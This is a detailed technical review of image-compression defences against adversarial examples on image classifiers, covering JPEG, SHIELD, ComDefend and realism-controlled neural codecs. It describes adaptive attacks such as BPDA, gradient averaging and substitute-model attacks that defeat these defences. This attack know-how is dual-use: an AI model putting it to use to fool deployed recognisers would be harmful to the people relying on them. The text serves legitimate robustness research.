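Guo and colleagues tested the defences on ImageNet with four attacks: FGSM, its iterative version I-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. When they transformed the images without retraining the network, cropping gave 40% to 60% accuracy, and total variance minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Retraining on transformed images improved every method, but the attacks were still designed for the old network. Guo and colleagues therefore also attacked the retrained networks directly, though still without including the transformation in the attack. JPEG and bit reduction were weak in this test, while the other three methods kept accuracy as high as 50%. Guo and colleagues concluded that a good defence should be random and hard to differentiate, but attackers soon found ways around both properties.

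*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) gives each 8×8 block a JPEG quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so that an attacker can't predict how a block will be compressed. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. The team tested SHIELD with a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows the percentage labelled correctly, with ε = 4/255 for I-FGSM and FGSM.

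| Defence | Clean | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 60.7 | 49.3 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

SHIELD beat every individual JPEG setting against I-FGSM and FGSM, but only by about three points, and it kept more accuracy on clean images than JPEG at quality 20. It compressed all 50,000 images in 150 seconds. An earlier version without the random quality settings or retraining came 16th out of more than 100 entries in a 2017 competition for defences.

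Strong enough compression will eventually remove the object along with the perturbation. In the JPEG rows, going from quality 100 to quality 20 raises accuracy under FGSM by about 12 points but lowers it on clean images by 7. Liu and colleagues found a worse trade-off with MobileNet, a small classifier built for phones. Quality 50 lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points, and FGSM still succeeded 62% of the time. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that strong compression harms clean accuracy, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place.

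In all these experiments, the attacker did not know about the compression. Guo and colleagues and the SHIELD team call this attacker "grey-box" because the attacker has full access to the original network. Räber and colleagues would call it a black-box attacker, the weakest of their three.

### Is it the loss of high frequencies?

The most common explanation is that perturbations consist of fine texture, which JPEG rounds most coarsely. Das and colleagues argue that attacks are not designed to match the frequencies of a real photograph, so they tend to add high frequencies.

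Liu and colleagues computed the DCT coefficients of FGSM perturbations and found that the perturbations were spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies. JPEG's quantization table is therefore badly suited to removing them, because its steps are smallest at the low frequencies, where much of the perturbation lies. At quality 90, the steps for brightness range from only about 2 to 24.

Liu and colleagues built on this finding with a defence called Feature Distillation, which replaces JPEG's quantization table. They measured how much each coefficient varies across clean images and assumed that a classifier relies most on those that vary most. The 15 most variable coefficients get a quantization step of 20, and the other 49 a step of 30. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that such settings have to be found by experiment.

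The one-pass version of the defence rounds an incoming picture's coefficients once with the new table. The two-pass version also uses this table when the camera first saves the picture, before the attacker can alter it. Every coefficient then starts at an exact multiple of its step, in the middle of its rounding interval. Rounding removes any shift smaller than half a step, and no shift can exceed 8ε, so a step larger than 16ε removes every perturbation within the budget. For ε = 0.01, or about 2.5/255, this requires a step of about 41. In tests with FGSM at five budgets, accuracy reached 100% at about the predicted step each time. A budget of 4/255 would need a step above 64, even for coefficients that carry the main shapes in the picture.

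Liu and colleagues tested both versions with MobileNet on ImageNet, using 100 images for each of six attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence. Average accuracy was 3.5% without a defence, 21% with JPEG at quality 90, 56% with the one-pass version and 91% with the two-pass version. Clean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 68.5%. Against FGSM, the one-pass version reached only 13%, so most of the benefit there came from controlling the camera.

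They also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it, which none of the earlier teams had done. The attack was BPDA, which runs the real defence on the forward pass and a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. Under this attack, an Inception v3 classifier with the one-pass version of the defence was right 10% of the time. Tripling the steps raised this to 60%, but left clean accuracy four points lower than with no defence.

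The SHIELD table is further evidence against the high-frequency explanation. At quality 100, every quantisation step is 1, so JPEG barely changes the high frequencies, yet accuracy under DeepFool rose from 9.8% to 74.4%. Das and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2017 and suggested that DeepFool might act mainly on colour, whose resolution JPEG lowers at any quality. Another likely reason is that attacks seeking the smallest change, such as DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, leave the image just across the classifier's decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can move it back.

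Flipping a picture left to right discards no information. In *An Efficient Pre-processing Method to Eliminate Adversarial Effects*, Wang, Wang and Yin (2019) flipped images that had fooled an Inception v3. Flipping alone restored the correct label for 71% of the DeepFool images and 80% of the Carlini–Wagner ones. It also restored 77% of the images from the weaker of two I-FGSM attacks, compared with 49% for compression with WebP, Google's image format. So when the attacker doesn't know about the defence, part of the recovery can come from disturbing the perturbation without removing any of it.

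### Are there too few bits to carry the perturbation?

At low bitrates, a codec maps many different pictures to the same bitstream, so with few enough bits it may be unable to record the difference between a clean picture and an attacked one.

Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, provide a way to test this. They attacked an Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures without accounting for compression, then compressed the attacked pictures to fixed PSNR levels. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 10/255 has a mean squared error of about 100, equivalent to a PSNR of 28 dB. A codec that reproduces the attacked picture at 31 dB makes a smaller error than that, so it can't have removed the whole perturbation. JPEG at 31 dB left accuracy at 26%, hardly above the 24% without compression. At 25 dB, where the codec's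 error was larger, accuracy rose to 46%.

Aydemir and colleagues mainly wanted to compare JPEG with JPEG 2000, which has no 8×8 blocks and therefore no seams between them. At equal PSNR, neither format was consistently better. JPEG 2000 was clearly ahead only when both compressed as strongly as the software allowed. At that setting, accuracy under FGSM with ε = 5/255 was 63% with JPEG 2000 and 48% with JPEG. Under BIM (another name for I-FGSM) with ε = 15/255, it was 51% and 23%. But the JPEG 2000 files were also smaller, at about 5 kilobytes compared with 9 to 11.5, so the gain may come from stronger compression rather than from a better transform. They did not report accuracy on clean images, so it is unknown how much such strong compression reduces it.

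#### ComDefend

*ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first prominent neural codec built as a defence. The codec consists of two nine-layer convolutional networks. The first turns each pixel's 24 bits of colour into a 12-bit code, and the second rebuilds the image from the codes. The classifier that receives the rebuilt image needs no changes.

During training, the two networks minimise

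L = 1/(2N) · Σ ‖Rec(Com(x) + φ) − x‖² + λ‖Com(x)‖²

Here Com is the compressing network, Rec is the reconstructing network, φ is random Gaussian noise and N is the number of images. The first term is the squared error. The second favours codes that are mostly zeros. It replaces the rate term in an ordinary codec's loss, but ComDefend has no entropy model and always uses 12 bits per pixel.

ComDefend adds strong noise to the 12 outputs just before a sigmoid function squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. Without the noise, the networks would store information in intermediate values, and rounding those to 0 or 1 would ruin the picture. The noise swamps small values, while large positive or negative ones survive and come out very close to 1 or 0. The networks therefore learn to write codes that lose little when rounded to bits. Jia and colleagues argue that learning to withstand this noise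 also helps the code withstand adversarial perturbations.

ComDefend's training used only the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10. It processes larger images patch by patch. The table shows the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 (on CIFAR-10) and a ResNet-101 (on ImageNet) labelled correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, ComDefend | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, ComDefend |
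|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 91 | 76 | 67 |
| FGSM | 20 | 84 | 3 | 56 |
| BIM | 0 | 41 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepFool | 1 | 88 | 1 | 53 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 87 | 0 | 54 |

ComDefend did worst against BIM, which keeps increasing the classifier's loss even after the label has changed, so its perturbation can be partly weakened and still fool the classifier. Retraining the classifier on ComDefend's output raised accuracy under BIM on CIFAR-10 only from 41% to 47%. Jia and colleagues report no attack that takes the defence into account, so all these figures are for an attacker unaware of it.

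ComDefend's effect probably comes more from what its networks learned to keep than from the length of its code. Jia and colleagues argue that the shorter code leaves an attacker fewer options. A 32×32 picture has 2^24,576 possible values at 24 bits per pixel, compared with 2^12,288 possible codes at 12. But the second number is still vast, and an attacker needs only one code that leads to a wrong label. Twelve bits per pixel is also about what PNG needs to store an ordinary photograph losslessly, whereas a typical camera JPEG uses about 2.4. Jia and colleagues chose 12 bits because it gave the best reconstructions, not because it removed the most perturbation.

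Plain JPEG may even protect better than ComDefend. Wang and colleagues compared the two on images that a ResNet-101 originally labelled correctly. Accuracy under I-FGSM was 72% with JPEG and 53% with ComDefend, while accuracy on clean images was 93% and 80%, respectively. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and reported JPEG at its best setting for each attack, but the gap on clean images is too large for that choice alone to explain.

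### Does compression return the picture to the natural ones?

Almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like a photograph, so natural images occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images. A classifier trains only on images from that region, and its answers elsewhere may be unreliable. Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that adversarial perturbations push an image out of the region and that JPEG compression brings it back. They reasoned that, since the photographs in ImageNet and similar collections are JPEGs, recompression should at least return an attacked image to the set of images that JPEG can produce.

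One study tested whether the direction of JPEG's changes matters or only their size. The researchers recorded how much JPEG changed each pixel value of an attacked image, shuffled those changes at random and added them to the attacked image. The shuffled changes had the same sizes as the real ones, but accuracy at ε = 1/255 was only 7%, compared with 48% for real JPEG. JPEG must therefore do more than add noise. This result is consistent with the idea that JPEG moves attacked images back towards natural images. It is equally consistent with the idea that rounding individual coefficients removes the perturbation, because shuffling destroys the effect of rounding too.

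Two other facts count against the idea, at least for JPEG. A JPEG file can hold a picture of pure noise, so the images JPEG can produce are far more varied than natural ones. Also, if perturbations pointed straight out of the set of JPEG images, recompression should remove large ones as well as small ones. But JPEG recovered little accuracy against perturbations of size 10/255. Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations.

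Rounding removes a perturbation where it is small compared with the step size, whatever its frequency. This explains why removal depends on the perturbation's size and why Feature Distillation's larger steps at low frequencies work. The idea that compression moves an image back towards natural images may suit neural codecs better, because their decoders learn from photographs what a picture should look like. But ComDefend was also trained only on clean images, and it recovered only 12% accuracy under BIM on ImageNet.

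### Video

These teams all worked with still images, so their figures can't be applied directly to video recognisers. If an attacker alters a single frame slightly, the change to the residual may round to zero, in which case the decoder will show the clean prediction. But a perturbation that survives in one frame becomes part of the prediction for the next, so an attacker who repeats it in every frame could keep it on screen using almost no extra bits, at least in parts of the scene that don't move.

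## Does the defence survive an attacker who knows about it?

An attacker who knows that a codec precedes the recogniser can look for a perturbation δ that still works after compression. Write f for the recogniser, g for the codec (encoding followed by decoding) and L for the loss. The unaware attacker raises L(f(x + δ), y), while the informed one raises L(f(g(x + δ)), y), the loss on the picture the recogniser will receive. Most early papers never tested their defence against the informed attack, but Feature Distillation did.

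PGD needs the gradient of this loss, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇L(f(z), y), taken at z = g(x)

The gradient that PGD follows is the product of J_g, the matrix of the codec's derivatives, and the recogniser's own gradient at the decoded picture. Rounding makes J_g zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow and accuracy stays high even if harmful perturbations exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the defence looks robust only because it makes gradients useless to the attack.

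### How defences hide gradients, and how attackers recover them

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways in which a defence can mask gradients:

- It can shatter them, so that they don't exist or are wrong, as JPEG's rounding does.
- It can make them random, as SHIELD does by drawing a JPEG quality for each block.
- It can make them explode or vanish by feeding the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, which acts like an extremely deep network.

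Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed an attack technique for each of these. They tried the techniques on nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference, and bypassed seven.

They addressed shattered gradients with BPDA, which keeps the real codec on the forward pass and replaces J_g with the derivatives of a smooth stand-in. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which treats the codec as if it returned its input unchanged. This is roughly true of any codec that reproduces pictures well.

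The earlier DCT coefficient of 35 decodes to 32 with a quantisation step of 16. A small change leaves the decoded value at 32, so the true gradient is zero. If a larger decoded value would raise the loss, an attack that replaces rounding with the identity when computing gradients raises the coefficient a little at every iteration, even though the decoded value doesn't change at first. Once the coefficient passes 40, the decoded value jumps to 48, so a change of just over 5 in the input becomes a change of 16 in the output. Rounding therefore enlarges the change when an attacker pushes a coefficient just past the edge of an interval.

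Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws of the transformation:

∇ₓL ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(gᵢ(x)), y)

An attacker doesn't have to try every combination of SHIELD's four quality levels, which number more than 10⁴⁷⁰ for the 784 blocks of a 224×224-pixel picture. The attacker can instead average the gradient over a sample of random draws. Averaging tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that depend on one particular draw and keep the parts that most draws share. With 30 independent draws, the random part shrinks by a factor of about 5.5, at 30 times the computation.

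Between them, these two techniques get around both properties that Guo and colleagues recommended for a defence. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also broke an initially promising defence that randomly resizes and pads each picture.

### JPEG with gradients

Richard Shin and Dawn Song had already defeated JPEG in *JPEG-resistant adversarial images* (2017) by building a version of it that an attacker can differentiate. Most of JPEG needs no change. The colour conversion, the DCT and their inverses are sums with fixed weights, so gradients pass through them exactly, and the attacker can leave out entropy coding because it loses nothing. Only rounding needs a substitute. One possibility is

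r(t) = round(t) + (t − round(t))³

which stays close to true rounding but has a slope of 3(t − round(t))². In the example above, t = 35/16 = 2.19, r(t) is 2.007 and the slope is about 0.1. Near the edge of the interval, where a small push matters most, the slope rises to 0.75.

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, measured how much such gradients help the attacker. They used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, and attacked with ten steps of I-FGSM at 4/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the attacker ignores the codec and when the attacker computes gradients through it.

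| Codec | Bits per pixel | ResNet50, unaware | ResNet50, informed | ViT, unaware | ViT, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5 | – | 3.5 | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.78 | 99.2 | 29.0 | 89.5 | 11.4 |
| ELIC | 0.14 | 98.0 | 53.8 | 98.1 | 50.0 |
| HiFiC | 0.15 | 97.1 | 37.9 | 99.1 | 26.2 |

Compression loses most of its benefit when the attacker knows about it, although it looks like a nearly complete defence against an unaware attacker. At a perturbation size of 8/255, no codec in the table keeps either classifier above 30% accuracy against the informed attacker.

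The neural codecs did better than JPEG in the table partly because they compressed the images more, using less than a fifth of the bits. Their lead shrinks at more similar bitrates. Against the informed attack, ResNet50 was 31.0% accurate with HiFiC at 0.43 bits per pixel and 22.4% accurate with JPEG at 0.35. For ViT, the figures were 21.2% and 13.5%.

The choice of attack matters just as much. Under FGSM, which takes one step, ResNet50 labelled 92% of these pictures correctly at 4/255 with no defence. High accuracy under FGSM on such an easy dataset is therefore little evidence that a defence works.

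### Attacking without the defence's gradients

An attacker can also avoid masked gradients by copying the whole system. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues attacked nine defences, including ComDefend and Feature Distillation, without looking inside them. Their attacker has some or all of the recogniser's training images and can send images to the defended system, which returns only a label.

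The attacker labels images by querying the recogniser with its defence switched on, trains a substitute network on them, generates new images near the old ones and repeats the process. The substitute therefore learns to imitate the recogniser and its defence together. Ordinary attacks on the substitute then produce images that may also fool the real system. This attacker has less information than a grey-box attacker, who can also see the recogniser's gradients.

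Mahmood and colleagues compared each defence with an undefended network under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, ComDefend did about as well as no defence and sometimes slightly worse. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, ComDefend raised accuracy by 8.84 percentage points on average. Feature Distillation gained 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had all the training images, but otherwise did about as well as no defence or worse. Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on each dataset.

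The two compression defences did little even against an attacker who couldn't query the system and trained a substitute model on the original labels. Under the most effective of six attacks, the network classified 38.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with no defence, 36.4% with ComDefend and 39.4% with Feature Distillation. ComDefend lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by 4 percentage points and Feature Distillation lowered it by 21.

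Where ComDefend did help, compression may have had little to do with it. The researchers point out that putting a codec in front of a classifier adds layers, and that a more complex network is slightly harder to copy. They ask why those layers should form a codec, when a deeper classifier might protect as well.

### When the attacker doesn't know the codec's settings

A platform might keep its codec secret or change the quality setting from picture to picture. In *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how far these measures protect a ResNet-20 classifier with 91.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their main codec was a 2020 design by Cheng and colleagues with six quality levels.

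When the attacker knew the codec and its setting, PGD at 16/255 cut accuracy to 18.75% at the lowest quality and 5.53% at the highest. Pictures attacked at one quality level were then tested at the others. The table shows accuracy in per cent at 4/255.

| Level the attacker assumed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.7 | 37.9 | 58.1 | 76.1 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
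| 4 | 48.7 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 37.3 | 53.8 | 66.3 |
| 6 | 49.6 | 60.2 | 65.1 | 58.0 | 39.1 | 32.5 |

The perturbations work best at the level the attacker made them for and are weaker at levels further away. An attack on level 1 left accuracy at level 6 as high as 87.2%. The figures in the first column may be low partly because strong compression damages even clean pictures this small.

Sui and colleagues therefore attacked two levels at once. To choose them, the attacker trains several copies of the codec at randomly chosen values of λ and measures how well an attack on each copy works on all the others. This gives each copy a curve of attack success against quality. For every pair of copies, the attacker takes the higher of the two curves at each point and calculates the area underneath. The attacker then picks the pair with the largest area, because it covers the range of qualities best.

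At 4/255, this attack reduced accuracy to an average of 46.8% over the six levels, compared with 53.3% for pairs chosen at random. At 16/255, the figures were 30.4% and 37.5%. The perturbations also worked against the hyperprior codec, which has a different design. There, the chosen pairs lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 8.2 points more than random pairs did.

Hiding the setting makes the attack harder but does not stop it. Switching between settings at random would probably not add much, since an attack on several settings at once already averages over a small set of transformations, as an attack on a randomised defence would. In all these tests, the attacker still knew the classifier.

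### Compressing the picture many times

Compressing a picture repeatedly seemed to be a much stronger defence. In the Imagenette experiments, Räber and colleagues computed gradients through every round and attacked at 8/255. ResNet50's accuracy was 21% after one round of JPEG at quality 25 but more than 90% after five, and even fifty rounds had a negligible effect on clean pictures. Seven rounds of ELIC or HiFiC raised accuracy to about 40%, although repeated HiFiC compression removed most of the colour. Räber and colleagues concluded that repetition significantly improves the defence.

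Later the same year, in *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues traced most of this effect to gradient masking. They let the attacker compute gradients through fewer rounds of JPEG than the defence used. The results below are for ImageNet, with PGD at 8/255.

| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 65.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 58.8 |
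| 50 | 5 | 43.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 68.1 |
| 0 | 25 | 78.9 |

Accuracy depends on the number of rounds in the attack and hardly at all on the number in the defence. An attacker can defeat a defence of fifty rounds by treating it as a single round. In the last row there is no defence, yet an attack with gradients from 25 rounds of JPEG lowered accuracy only from 80.6% to 78.9%.

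The cubic substitute for rounding suggests why. In the first round, a coefficient at t = 2.19 has a slope of about 0.1. The substitute moves it to 2.007, where its slope in the second round is about 0.0001. Most coefficients similarly end up close to whole numbers, so after a few rounds almost no gradient remains, and the few coefficients with larger slopes determine its direction. The picture barely changes after the first round, which is why gradients from one round still work against a defence that uses fifty.

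### Eight codec settings on ImageNet

Repeated JPEG was one part of *Keep It Real*. For the main experiments, Räber and colleagues put six codecs in front of ResNet50 and ViT, and ran MRIC and CRDR at both low and high realism. Besides ordinary PGD, which ignores the codec, and white-box PGD, which uses the codec's own gradients, they built four attacks:

- BPDA with the identity as its stand-in.
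- BPDA with a U-Net, an image-to-image network that they trained for 20 passes over the data to imitate each codec.
- An attack on the codec alone, which tries to make the reconstruction as different as possible from the input and ignores the classifier.
- An attack on codecs with a realism control, which takes its gradients from a different realism setting than the defence uses.

The table gives ResNet50's accuracy in per cent at 4/255. The "lowest" column includes all the attacks, and the last column divides that lowest figure by clean accuracy.

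| Codec | Clean | Unaware PGD | White-box PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net | Lowest | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7% |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 | 11.8 | 19% |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 27% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 | 16.3 | 35% |
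| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 51.0 | 26.7 | – | – | 26.7 | 51% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 34.5 | 56% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 59.3 | 39.0 | – | – | 39.0 | 62% |

The hyperprior codec's apparent invulnerability to white-box PGD must reflect a failure of the attack. Accuracy was 78.84% under this attack and 78.73% on clean pictures, but the unaware attacker reduced it to 48.8%. An attacker with full knowledge can always run the unaware attack too, so should do at least as well. Using the U-Net's gradients in place of the codec's reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

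Räber and colleagues do not say which operation in the hyperprior codec masks the gradient, but rounding is the likely cause. If it passes back a gradient of zero, PGD never leaves its random starting point. The attack on the codec alone depends on the same gradients, and it also left accuracy at 78.8%. The stand-ins work so well because this codec, at the setting they chose, changes the picture very little. Clean accuracy hardly falls, so even the identity function is a good approximation of it.

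With CRDR and HiFiC, by contrast, white-box PGD does far more damage than either stand-in, even though it ran for only ten steps and the U-Net attack ran for 100. These codecs alter the image more, by blurring it or adding texture that was not in the original, and the U-Net apparently did not approximate these changes closely enough.

ViT was generally easier to attack. Its lowest accuracy at 4/255 was 0.2% with the hyperprior codec, 0.9% with JPEG, 10.1% with HiFiC and 14.1% with ELIC. With CRDR, it was 14.4% at low realism and 27.3% at high realism.

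### Does realism itself protect?

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a compression defence hard to attack. They give two reasons. A realistic reconstruction has fewer artefacts, so it stays close to the photographs the classifier was trained on. It also contains invented detail, such as plausible leaves in place of the real ones, and this detail may cover up the perturbation.

CRDR offers the cleanest comparison, because both realism settings decode the same bitstream. At 4/255, accuracy was 34.5% at high realism and 16.3% at low realism. Part of this gap exists because clean accuracy is also higher at high realism, but CRDR still keeps 56% of its clean accuracy at high realism, compared with 35% at low realism. For MRIC, the shares are 62% and 51%. Accuracy under attack also rose steadily as realism increased. It did not rise steadily with distortion, because too little left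 the perturbation in place and too much destroyed the picture.

Ten steps make a weak test, however. The next table shows ResNet50's accuracy with CRDR on 5,000 pictures as white-box PGD runs for longer.

| Steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2 | 36.1 | 8.6 | 24.4 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 23.3 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 20.8 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
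| 200 | 7.7 | 19.9 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Nearly half of the protection at 4/255 disappears between 10 and 400 attack steps, but the advantage of higher realism remains. After 400 steps, the high-realism setting keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism setting keeps 17%. So within one codec, increasing realism helps against this attack, and the high setting's better clean accuracy doesn't account for the benefit. But the classifier is still right less than a fifth of the time, so it is not secure.

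The comparison between different codecs supports the claim much less. HiFiC was designed for realism, and ResNet50 is about as accurate on its clean output as on that of ELIC or high-realism CRDR. Yet at 4/255, ResNet50's lowest accuracy was 11.8% with HiFiC, compared with 16.4% with ELIC and 34.5% with CRDR. Even CRDR and MRIC at low realism did better than HiFiC. The order of HiFiC, ELIC and CRDR was the same with ViT. Räber and colleagues treat HiFiC as the realistic counterpart of the hyperprior codec. HiFiC does beat that codec, but the hyperprior codec was barely compressing anything that mattered to the classifier. Realism alone is therefore not enough to provide the protection seen with CRDR.

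Even within CRDR and MRIC, the gain could come from LPIPS, whose weight rises with the realism control. Separating the two effects would require a codec trained with only one of the two loss terms.

Räber and colleagues argue that greater realism does not simply mask gradients better. They plotted the loss around attacked pictures and found a standard deviation of 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. Both CRDR settings make the loss surface rougher, which suggests some masking, but the high-realism setting makes it no rougher than the low-realism one.

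An attacker can also borrow gradients from another realism setting. At 8/255, the low setting's own gradients worked best against it, but the high setting was more vulnerable to gradients from a much less realistic decoder, which lowered its accuracy to 21.2%, compared with 24.3% under its own gradients. High realism therefore seems to hide a little of the gradient, though the effect is small compared with the gap of more than 12 points that remains between the two settings.

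CRDR's decoder is deterministic, so it generates the same detail every time it reads the same bits. An informed attacker can therefore calculate that detail in advance, and can even alter it. Räber and colleagues found that the perturbations from white-box attacks mostly followed the edges of objects instead of covering the picture evenly. At the high-realism setting, the attack also changed the generated texture, and the result still looked natural to a person.

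Realism also did not help classifiers that were already robust. Placing high-realism, high-quality CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained classifiers lowered each one's accuracy at 4/255 by 4 to 6 points. The codec may discard features those classifiers rely on. Räber and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds, and they left out diffusion codecs, the most realistic kind, because attacking them takes too much computation.

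### What a claim of robustness should withstand

An attack should run until accuracy stops falling. Accuracy with high-realism CRDR was almost twice as high after ten steps, the default in both papers by Räber and colleagues, as after 400. Going from 200 to 400 steps lowered it by only 0.7 points at 4/255, so it had nearly stopped falling under this attack. A different loss or a better gradient could still lower it further.

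Testing with a larger budget shows whether the attack works at all. An attacker who can change every pixel enough can erase the original picture, so a working attack must push accuracy towards zero. In tests by Räber and colleagues, white-box PGD at 16/255 and 400 steps reduced accuracy to 0.02% for JPEG, 0.3% for low-realism CRDR and 1.3% for high-realism CRDR, but only to 77.8% for the hyperprior codec. That last figure is not credible as a measure of robustness, and neither is the codec's 79% at smaller budgets.

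Testers should try stand-in gradients as well as the codec's true gradient, because neither is reliably stronger. At 4/255, the true gradient worked better against high-realism CRDR. At 16/255, the U-Net stand-in reduced accuracy to 8.0% and the true gradient only to 13.9%, though the U-Net attack took ten times as many steps. For a defence that applies a codec several times, the stand-in can simply be the same codec applied once.

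A random-gradient control tests whether the codec's gradient is useful to the attacker. The tester replaces that gradient with random numbers and reruns the attack with nothing else changed. With the hyperprior codec at 4/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 78.9% with the real gradient and 79.2% with the random one. At 16/255, the attack with the random gradient was slightly stronger.

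## How does compression compare with other defences?

ResNet50 correctly labels about a fifth of ImageNet pictures under a long white-box attack at 4/255 when the pictures pass through high-realism CRDR first. The two main alternatives to compression are adversarial training, which changes the recogniser, and diffusion purification, which changes the picture, as a codec does.

### Adversarial training

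Adversarial training teaches a network to give attacked pictures their correct labels. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it in 2017, training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The inner maximum is an attack, in which PGD finds a perturbation of each training picture that raises the loss. The training step then changes θ to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. Because the network keeps changing, the perturbations have to be recomputed at every training step. With ten PGD steps, one training step needs eleven gradient computations instead of one.

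After adversarial training, the network runs at its normal speed. It has no rounding step, so an attacker can usually apply PGD to it directly, which makes a PGD test more informative than it is for a codec. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, each new recogniser needs its own compute-heavy training, and the robustness may not extend to kinds of attack left out of training.

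### Diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues introduced diffusion purification in 2022 with a method called DiffPure. It mixes the incoming picture with random noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise:

x(t) = √α(t) · x' + √(1 − α(t)) · n

Here x' is the attacked picture, n is Gaussian noise, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model then reconstructs a natural picture from the noisy one. The recogniser does not need to be retrained.

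Choosing t, which sets how much noise DiffPure adds, involves the same compromise as choosing a codec's quality setting. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much removes detail that the recogniser needs. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, give t = 0.075 as DiffPure's tuned value. With their noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 33 on the 0–255 scale, eight times a perturbation budget of 4/255.

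Fu and colleagues also prove that enough noise makes a classifier's most likely answer the same for the attacked picture as for the clean one. The noise level σ, relative to the picture, must satisfy

σ > 2‖δ‖₂ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where ‖δ‖₂ is the perturbation's Euclidean length, p₁ is the probability of the correct label on a noisy clean picture, p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. But a 224×224 colour picture that changes by 4/255 everywhere has ‖δ‖₂ ≈ 6.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the theorem requires σ to be about 4.7, or nearly five times the whole brightness range. DiffPure's noise on that scale is 0.13. The evidence that diffusion works at usable noise levels therefore comes from experiments, as it does for codecs.

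### Accuracy under the same budget

Räber and colleagues compared CRDR at high realism with two diffusion purifiers and two adversarially trained models on ImageNet. The attack was PGD with ten steps at 4/255. The last column shows accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

| Defence | Type | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | Adversarial training | 62.42 | 33.20 | 53% |
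| Wong and colleagues (2020) | Adversarial training | 53.83 | 28.04 | 52% |
| Nie and colleagues (2022) | Diffusion | 75.48 | 38.71 | 51% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | Diffusion | 66.21 | 42.15 | 64% |
| CRDR, high realism | Compression | 61.72 | 35.88 | 58% |

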